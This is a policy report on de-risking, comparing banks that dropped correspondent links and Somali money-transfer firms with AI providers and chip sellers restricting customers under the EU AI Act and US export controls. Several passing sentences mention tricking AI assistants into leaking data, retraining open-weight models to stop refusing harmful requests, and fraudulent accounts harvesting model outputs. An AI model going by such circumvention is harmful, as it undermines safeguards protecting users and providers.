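The direction of these results is more certain than their size. A bank's own clients should suffer more than the average exporter in its town, yet the four-year estimate for clients is smaller. This may be because the data on firms' main banks cover mostly larger companies. The 2023 version also follows 23,751 exporters but has survey data on lost correspondents from only 23 local banks. If one of those banks got into trouble for another reason, exporters in many towns could have suffered at once. The researchers adjusted for local banks' lending and financial strength, which only partly addresses this problem.

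They also checked whether the losses showed up in national trade, since rival firms might have taken over the orders. Across 17 countries, export growth was on average 8 percentage points lower in those that had lost many correspondents than in those that had lost few or none. This comparison is less reliable than the one between firms, but it suggests that domestic rivals didn't pick up all the lost business.

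### Barclays and the Somali money-transfer firms

Somalis abroad sent money home through specialist firms because war had left the country without a working banking system and, according to the New Statesman (2013), companies such as Western Union did not operate there. The largest of these firms, Dahabshiil, collected money from people in Britain and paid it out to their relatives in Somalia. It needed a British bank account to do so.

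In May 2013 Barclays announced that it would close the accounts of almost 250 money-transfer firms by 10 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2014). It was the last major British bank serving Somali money-transfer firms. Barclays said that some of the firms lacked the checks needed to spot crime, as WardheerNews' *Somali remittances granted reprieve* reports. It also feared being penalised itself, and pointed to banks fined "hundreds of millions", according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. Dahabshiil, one of the firms, had been a customer for 15 years and insisted its controls were sound.

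Dahabshiil sued, arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position. On 5 November 2013 a High Court judge ordered Barclays to keep serving Dahabshiil until the trial, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013). In April 2014 Dahabshiil got the account closure postponed until October. The case gave it about 15 months beyond the original deadline to find another bank.

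This protection was useful, but competition law can rarely provide it. If five banks serve a trade and leave one after another, probably only the last is dominant enough for a competition claim to succeed. That bank has no more reason to stay than the others had, and may have less, because the customers they dropped will come to it.

Campaigners said Somalia received $1.2 billion a year in remittances, more than its aid, foreign investment and exports combined, according to COMPAS's *Saving the lifeline*, an Oxford University study of the campaign. Estimates of remittances' share of the economy ranged from a quarter to a half, mostly because nobody knew how big the Somali economy was. The amount directly at stake was the money sent from Britain, which Oxfam put at more than £100 million a year, roughly an eighth of the total at 2013 exchange rates. That was more than the £63 million in aid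 Britain had pledged to Somalia for 2012–13.

The Council on Foreign Relations predicted "devastating effects" on Somalia's recovery, but nobody seems to have measured whether remittances fell or by how much. The head of the Somali Bankers Association still put them at 25% of the economy in an article from The Banker reposted by Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews (2023). So the money kept coming, though families may have paid more or waited longer for it. Without those measurements, the case is weak evidence of how a bank's exit affected Somali families, though it is good evidence of how a bank decides to leave.

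### Regulation, low profit or mergers?

Mergers explain very little of the decline. If two correspondent banks merge, two links can become one without anybody losing service, but most mergers between major banks happened before 2012. Rice and von Peter also found that a rise in bank concentration did not help predict a country's losses once they accounted for other factors.

Regulation is harder to separate from low profit as a cause. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, about 40% of banks said they had ended links because of a change in business strategy, and 22% gave compliance or reputation as a reason. About a third said that links were no longer profitable or cost-effective, because of due diligence or for other economic reasons. That answer combines the two causes. So does the worked example, where the bank closes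 the account because the fee is small relative to the cost of the checks and the possible fine, so either a higher fee or a milder rule could have kept it open.

The reasons given for dropping customers also depend on which banks are asked. In a World Bank survey in 2014–15, 95% of large international banks named money-laundering concerns as a cause, compared with 19% of local and regional banks. Large banks have an interest in blaming rules they would like governments to relax. But when Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks in 2019, 37% said the main reason was too little business to justify the extra checks, and 32% blamed stricter enforcement. Only 3% mentioned lower demand from customers.

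The pattern across countries suggests that regulation mattered most in places with a bad reputation. The average loss of links was 24%, but countries that FATF had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost 20 to 25 percentage points more than others. Regulation doesn't explain everything, though. According to CPMI, Northern Europe lost 36% of its links and Middle Africa only 21%, and banks are unlikely to have seen Northern Europe as the bigger money-laundering risk. Ordinary cost-cutting after the 2008 financial crisis probably caused much of the decline there.

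Africa's links fell by only 0.5% in 2012. The annual loss reached 3.7% in 2015, the year after BNP Paribas's fine, and 5.8% in 2016. Stricter enforcement probably sped up a decline that had already begun for other reasons.

### Proportionate checks

In 2014 FATF criticised banks for dropping whole categories of customers to avoid risk instead of managing it, and told them to judge customers case by case. This advice is sensible but works only if a review can tell good customers from bad ones. In the worked example, a bank has 250 such accounts, one of them dangerous. If a $30,000 review reliably identifies that one, the other 249 earn the bank about $5 million a year. If it can't, the 250 accounts together lose $7.5 million.

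In February 2025 FATF changed its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower (FATF, 2025). Supervisors must also take banks' own safeguards into account so that banks don't do more than the risk requires. The standards now say "proportionate" instead of "commensurate", meaning that measures should match the level of risk and effectively reduce it. In June FATF issued guidance aimed partly at people in poor, rural or fragile places who can't easily prove their identity, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025).

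The changes should help a low-risk customer, such as a farmer who wants a basic savings account. They will probably do less for a firm like Dahabshiil, because a bank can hardly classify payments into a war zone as low-risk. They also leave the fines in place. In the worked example, the expected penalty is as large as the fee, so even with a free review the bank would only break even on the account.

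### Have the links come back?

Links were still declining in every major region in 2022, although they rose 14% in Central Asia, a smaller area within Asia. This may be because trade with Russia began to pass through Central Asia after Western sanctions. If so, banks came back for the business rather than because the rules had changed.

The BIS's public annual series ended with the 2022 data, so it can't show whether the 2025 revisions have helped. According to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026), a trade-press article, the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025, but the network is still smaller than it was before 2014. In October 2025, Smets, a BIS official, still listed the loss of correspondent banks among the reasons sending money abroad is expensive (*Cross-border payments*, 2025). The average cost of sending $200 was 6.5%, or $13.

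### What carries over to other sellers

Any seller that can be fined for a customer's wrongdoing, including one that sells AI services or chips, has a reason to drop customers who bring in little money. The cost of checking a customer depends only partly on how much that customer buys, so sellers drop small customers first. Large fines deter careless selling, but beyond a certain size they also make it unprofitable to serve honest customers whom the seller can't distinguish from dishonest ones.

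A bank also earns nothing extra for the good that a risky but honest customer does. Barclays would have earned the same fee from Dahabshiil whether the money bought school books or luxury cars. A regulator could partly correct this by promising not to fine a bank that has done a proper review. In the worked example, that promise turns a loss of $30,000 into a profit of $20,000. Banks might then do the paperwork and stop looking for crime, so the regulator has to inspect the quality of the reviews.

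Sharing the checks helps too. According to Smets, every bank in a payment chain repeats the same checks, and a BIS project called Mandala is testing a system that does them once and gives the other banks proof. If ten banks split the $30,000 review, the account would lose only $3,000 a year, and a fee increase of just over 6% would make it profitable.

Dropped customers may also move to places where regulators see less. Most countries that lost correspondent banking links received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012, and Rice and von Peter suggest that some of the money may have travelled through informal cash networks or cryptocurrency platforms. This is unconfirmed because payments outside the banks are hard to count. There is better evidence that customers moved to different banks. *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* (Borchert, De Haas and Kirschenmann)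 reports that local banks partly replaced their lost correspondents with new ones from Russia and Austria. When fines from US regulators push a payment from a New York bank to one in Moscow, the New York bank has a cleaner record, but US investigators may find the payment harder to trace.

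## Checks on who uses AI, and where it is sold

AI companies have kept several products out of whole countries and blamed regulators. So far, few of these decisions have come from a duty to check customers. In Europe the companies mostly cited privacy or competition law, and the EU AI Act's main duties don't apply until December 2027. Sellers of advanced chips are more like the banks that dropped money-transfer firms, because the US can penalise them when chips they sold to a customer reach someone barred from having them.

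### What the EU AI Act requires so far

The AI Act puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them at work. A company that sells software for screening job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give the new dates:

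| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models: documentation, and risk checks for the most capable | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

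From December 2027, an employer that screens applicants with AI will have to follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's safety or rights, the AI Act requires it to stop using the system immediately and tell the provider and the regulator. The EU's supply-chain directive, by contrast, makes suspension a last resort. Immediate suspension seems reasonable for AI screening because the rule protects applicants, who usually lose little when an employer switches off a faulty tool.

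None of this requires a provider to investigate its customers in general. The ban on intimate images comes closest. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council suggest safeguards such as filters, limits on use and ways to detect abuse. A provider that runs its system through its own website might also have to follow up reports of misuse.

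An image company can therefore keep its European customers by improving its filters. It could also stop Europeans from editing any photos of people, which would be simpler but would block harmless edits too, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of which response companies prefer.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also gives providers a chance to fix problems before taking stronger measures. The European Commission says the office's first choice is to talk with the provider. If talks fail, the office can demand changes, ask the provider to withdraw a model, or impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a provider offers commitments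 to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The OECD has its own voluntary standard, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its committees approved the text on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026), and it published the guidance on 19 February (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). The guidance applies the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies to companies that develop or use AI. The campaign network OECD Watch finds it useful but is disappointed that it doesn't identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. Because the guidance carries no penalties, it gives a company little reason to leave a market or to improve.

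### Checks on chip buyers and cloud customers

US rules on chips are stricter about who the customer is. A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In June 2026 the government confirmed that this requirement also covers sales to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. A seller may therefore need the same licence to supply a data centre in Malaysia as one in Shanghai if the Malaysian centre's parent company is Chinese. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

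In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports, published a list of warning signs that a buyer may be passing chips on. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they include an unknown delivery address and a data centre that can't show it has the infrastructure to run the chips. Mondaq reports another sign, a cloud company that can't confirm its own customers are based outside China. The list is guidance, but a seller that ignores a warning sign may give the government evidence that it had "reason to know" about a violation.

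A seller might refuse a customer it is unsure about because US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale. Suppose a reseller would make $500,000 on a $10 million server order. If the penalty is $20 million, the reseller should refuse the order when it thinks the chance of paying the penalty is above 2.5%. A chip designer that makes $7 million on the same order could accept a chance of up to 35%.

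When chips are scarce and another customer is waiting to buy the same servers at the same price, the seller loses nothing by refusing the first one, so even a very small risk is enough reason to refuse. A rule that did little harm to honest buyers when chips were plentiful could shut them out during a shortage.

Cloud companies rent out computing power instead of shipping it. The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence may require sellers to get a licence for chips that a cloud company uses to train models for firms based in China. But no general US rule requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

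The proposal, which never took effect, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, their procedures for customers they couldn't verify should have included refusing an account, allowing limited access during the check, or closing an existing account. Limited access is a good idea, because a genuine start-up with unusual paperwork could begin work during the check. A cloud company that refuses customers today is therefore responding to export law or its own policies, not to this proposal.

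### AI products withheld from Europe

Most of the products that companies have withheld from Europe arrived later:

| Product | Elsewhere | In the EU | Law the dispute was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Available throughout | Blocked 31 March 2023, back 28 April | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | US and UK, March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | US, September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy |
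| Llama models that process images (Meta) | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US, October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| Siri AI on iPhones | Announced June 2026, in beta | Not available by 2 November 2026 | Competition |

Meta withheld Llama models from Europe because it was unsure whether privacy law allowed it to train models on European users' data. In July 2024 it blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment, which is easy to misread as a complaint about the AI Act, adopted that year. The licence still let Europeans use finished products that contained the models, so the restriction affected developers more than ordinary users.

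Apple's latest delay is the best documented. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the biggest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple says regulators want it to let any AI assistant read private data and control other apps, without adequate protection for users. It designed an intermediary for rival assistants and proposed to phase it in over 18 months, with Siri AI on sale in the meantime.

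The European Commission rejects this account. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the decision was Apple's alone and that nothing in the DMA stops a company from launching new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). In the Commission's view, Apple was asking for an 18-month exemption, during which rivals would not have had an equal chance.

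Apple said EU users would get Siri AI on Mac computers and its Vision headset. Only the versions for the iPhone, the iPad and the watch, which needs an iPhone, are missing. The AI Act and EU privacy law apply to all of these devices, so neither can explain the difference. The DMA can, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under it but not the Mac's.

It is still unclear whether Apple couldn't comply or was bargaining. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Bloomberg's Mark Gurman sees the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the German technology site mobiFlip suspects that Siri AI isn't finished. The site argues that Apple could have launched without some features, as Google does with Gemini, and guesses that Siri AI will arrive in spring 2027.

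Apple's security concern is serious, since attackers can trick AI assistants into giving away data, but bargaining probably played a part too. Apple can withhold a feature and lose few sales, because most Europeans will go on buying iPhones without it, whereas a company that withheld its only product would lose all its sales. *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) reports that by October Apple was describing its work with the EU as "constructive", although it was also keeping its new HomeView home tablet out of Europe.

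The earlier delay was similar. Apple blamed the DMA in June 2024, and Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. It arrived in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so some of the delay may have been due to translation work. Stan (2026) points out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date this time.

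Delay can also give users a better product. After Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data and let people object to having their data used for training. These changes gave people more control. OpenAI also asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, but this probably protected few children because they could lie about their age.

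Italy's block on ChatGPT also provides rare evidence of what users do when a service disappears. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet restrictions. The size of the fall is hard to believe, because many programmers weren't yet using ChatGPT, but the quick recovery is plausible. A block today could be more disruptive, since many more people depend on these tools.

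### Services closed to countries and owners

OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, but many Chinese developers used its models through its API. In June 2024 it told them it would block API traffic from China starting on 9 July. OpenAI said it was enforcing its existing list of supported countries. Chinese rivals, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, immediately offered cheap or free help to developers who wanted to switch. Microsoft's Chinese cloud business kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible customers, so some Chinese companies could still use them.

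In September 2025, Anthropic went further and stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. A software company in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic argued that the Chinese authorities could force such companies to share data, and that the companies could use its models to help China's military or train competing models.

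No due diligence mandate required either decision. Anthropic's reasons were partly about security and partly commercial, because a company that trains a rival model on Claude's answers is also taking Anthropic's business. But an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". That makes it harder to dismiss the security argument as an excuse for dropping unprofitable customers.

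An ownership rule is easy to apply but crude. It treats a games studio and a weapons contractor alike if both have Chinese parent companies, and an owner with 49% may have almost as much influence as one with 51%. Assessing how each company uses AI would be fairer, but the provider would need to know what happens inside a customer that may be legally required to keep secrets from it. A firm ownership rule is therefore easier to defend for the most dangerous abilities than for ordinary office work.

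### Chip makers that dropped customers

The clearest cases of a chipmaker refusing customers come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a processor from Huawei, which TSMC isn't allowed to supply. TSMC traced the chip to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, news reports said TSMC had also cut off PowerAIR, a Singaporean customer, after a similar review.

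TSMC investigated these two customers individually, but its next decision applied to Chinese design companies as a group. In November 2024 it told them that it would stop making their most advanced AI chips, reportedly because the US government had ordered it to. The PowerAIR case is a better example of withdrawal because TSMC was reacting to the risk posed by one customer, not complying with an export restriction.

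These refusals may have been what the US government wanted. The rule, like the American import ban on goods from Xinjiang, is meant to stop the trade, and a seller can't improve the conduct of a customer that is secretly buying for Huawei. The rule harms an honest data-centre company in Singapore that loses its supplier, but not every refused order should be counted as that kind of harm.

There are no good public figures on how many honest buyers have lost access. Chip makers and cloud companies don't publish how many customers they refuse in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, or why. Sales figures can't be used to work this out, because a multinational may pay for chips through its Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere. The banking evidence suggests that small customers in such countries will have the most trouble, but nobody has shown this for chips.

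### Resellers and open-weight models

Smugglers and resellers fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about who would use their equipment. A buyer who lies can deceive even a supplier that checks documents carefully.

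In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, partly through services that resell access. If the allegation is true, refusing to serve Chinese companies made them harder to identify without keeping them out. A reseller can mix their requests with those of ordinary customers, so the provider has to detect misuse from behaviour alone.

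Open-weight models are a simpler substitute. Their makers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run on their own computers. The maker can't see what users do with it or take it back, and a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. EU law makes some allowance for this. Under the ban on intimate images, a provider that learns of misuse, including misuse of an open-source system, must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. That may mean little more than improving the next version, because the old one is already on people's computers.

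Refusing suspicious customers can therefore increase misuse. Suppose 100 customers look risky and five of them intend harm. If a provider serves all 100 and its monitoring stops four of the five, one succeeds. If it refuses all 100 and three of the five find an open-weight model that works just as well, three succeed and 95 honest customers lose the service. In this example, refusing all 100 reduces misuse only if none of the five finds a substitute.

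The effect of refusing a customer depends on how good the substitutes are. Refusing someone who wants insulting messages written achieves little, because almost any model can write them. A provider should be much more willing to refuse someone who needs help that only the strongest closed models can give, since that person has no alternative. Monitoring also has to work before the damage is done, because it's no use discovering afterwards that a customer got instructions for a weapon. Providers know more than anyone else about how much misuse their monitoring catches, but they publish too little to settle which customers they should refuse.

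### Helping sellers keep honest customers

A safe harbour, like the promise not to fine a bank that has done a proper review, could also protect chip sellers. The reseller with the $10 million order could spend $50,000 on a check and still make $450,000. But a smuggler only has to produce convincing documents once, so protection should also depend on checks after delivery, such as asking the customer to prove months later that the servers are still in its data centre. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. If this works, sellers could supply buyers they are unsure about and watch for diversion, instead of refusing them at the start.

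Scaling the checks to the risk would spare many small buyers. The US guidance already suggests closer checks on data centres that need more than 10 megawatts. A server with eight chips uses roughly 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power about 1,000 servers, far more than a university department would buy. But smugglers can split a large order into small ones, so sellers would still need to notice when several new customers share an address.

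Scaling by company size is less precise. The EU's amendments reduce the maximum fines for companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 million that breaks the rules on high-risk systems now risks a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million, so it has less reason to leave the market. For companies just above the usual definition of a small business, the reduction sensibly excludes fines for banned practices, because a small company can do as much harm as a large one with an app that undresses people in photos.

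Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when few customers are dishonest. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are secretly buying for someone else. A check that catches 90% of the dishonest customers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 18 dishonest customers and 499 honest ones, so more than 96% of the flagged customers are honest. If a fuller review costs $2,000 per customer and an honest customer brings in $1,000 a year, a company that looks only a year ahead will close all 517 accounts without reviewing any of them.

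If four cloud companies shared the review, as banks could, each would pay $500, which would make the honest customers worth keeping. But one mistake could then lock a customer out of all four companies. Customers need a way to correct the shared record, and each company should still decide for itself whether to serve them.

Customers can challenge a refusal only if they know the reason for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend someone for illegal content or for breaking their terms, but this doesn't help a customer who never got an account. The US proposal on cloud customers would have included a way for legitimate customers to get mistakes corrected. A seller shouldn't tell a possible smuggler exactly which warning sign led to the refusal, but it could say whether the problem was ownership, identity or intended use, and let the customer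 send more evidence to a person who can reverse the decision.

Regulators could also require large sellers to report how many customers they refuse each year, by country and type of reason, and how many get the decision reversed. Researchers could study the loss of correspondent banks because the payment network's records showed which links had disappeared. No comparable record exists for AI services or chips. Without one, companies can blame regulation for every customer they drop, regulators can deny it, and anyone else is unlikely to prove either of them wrong.
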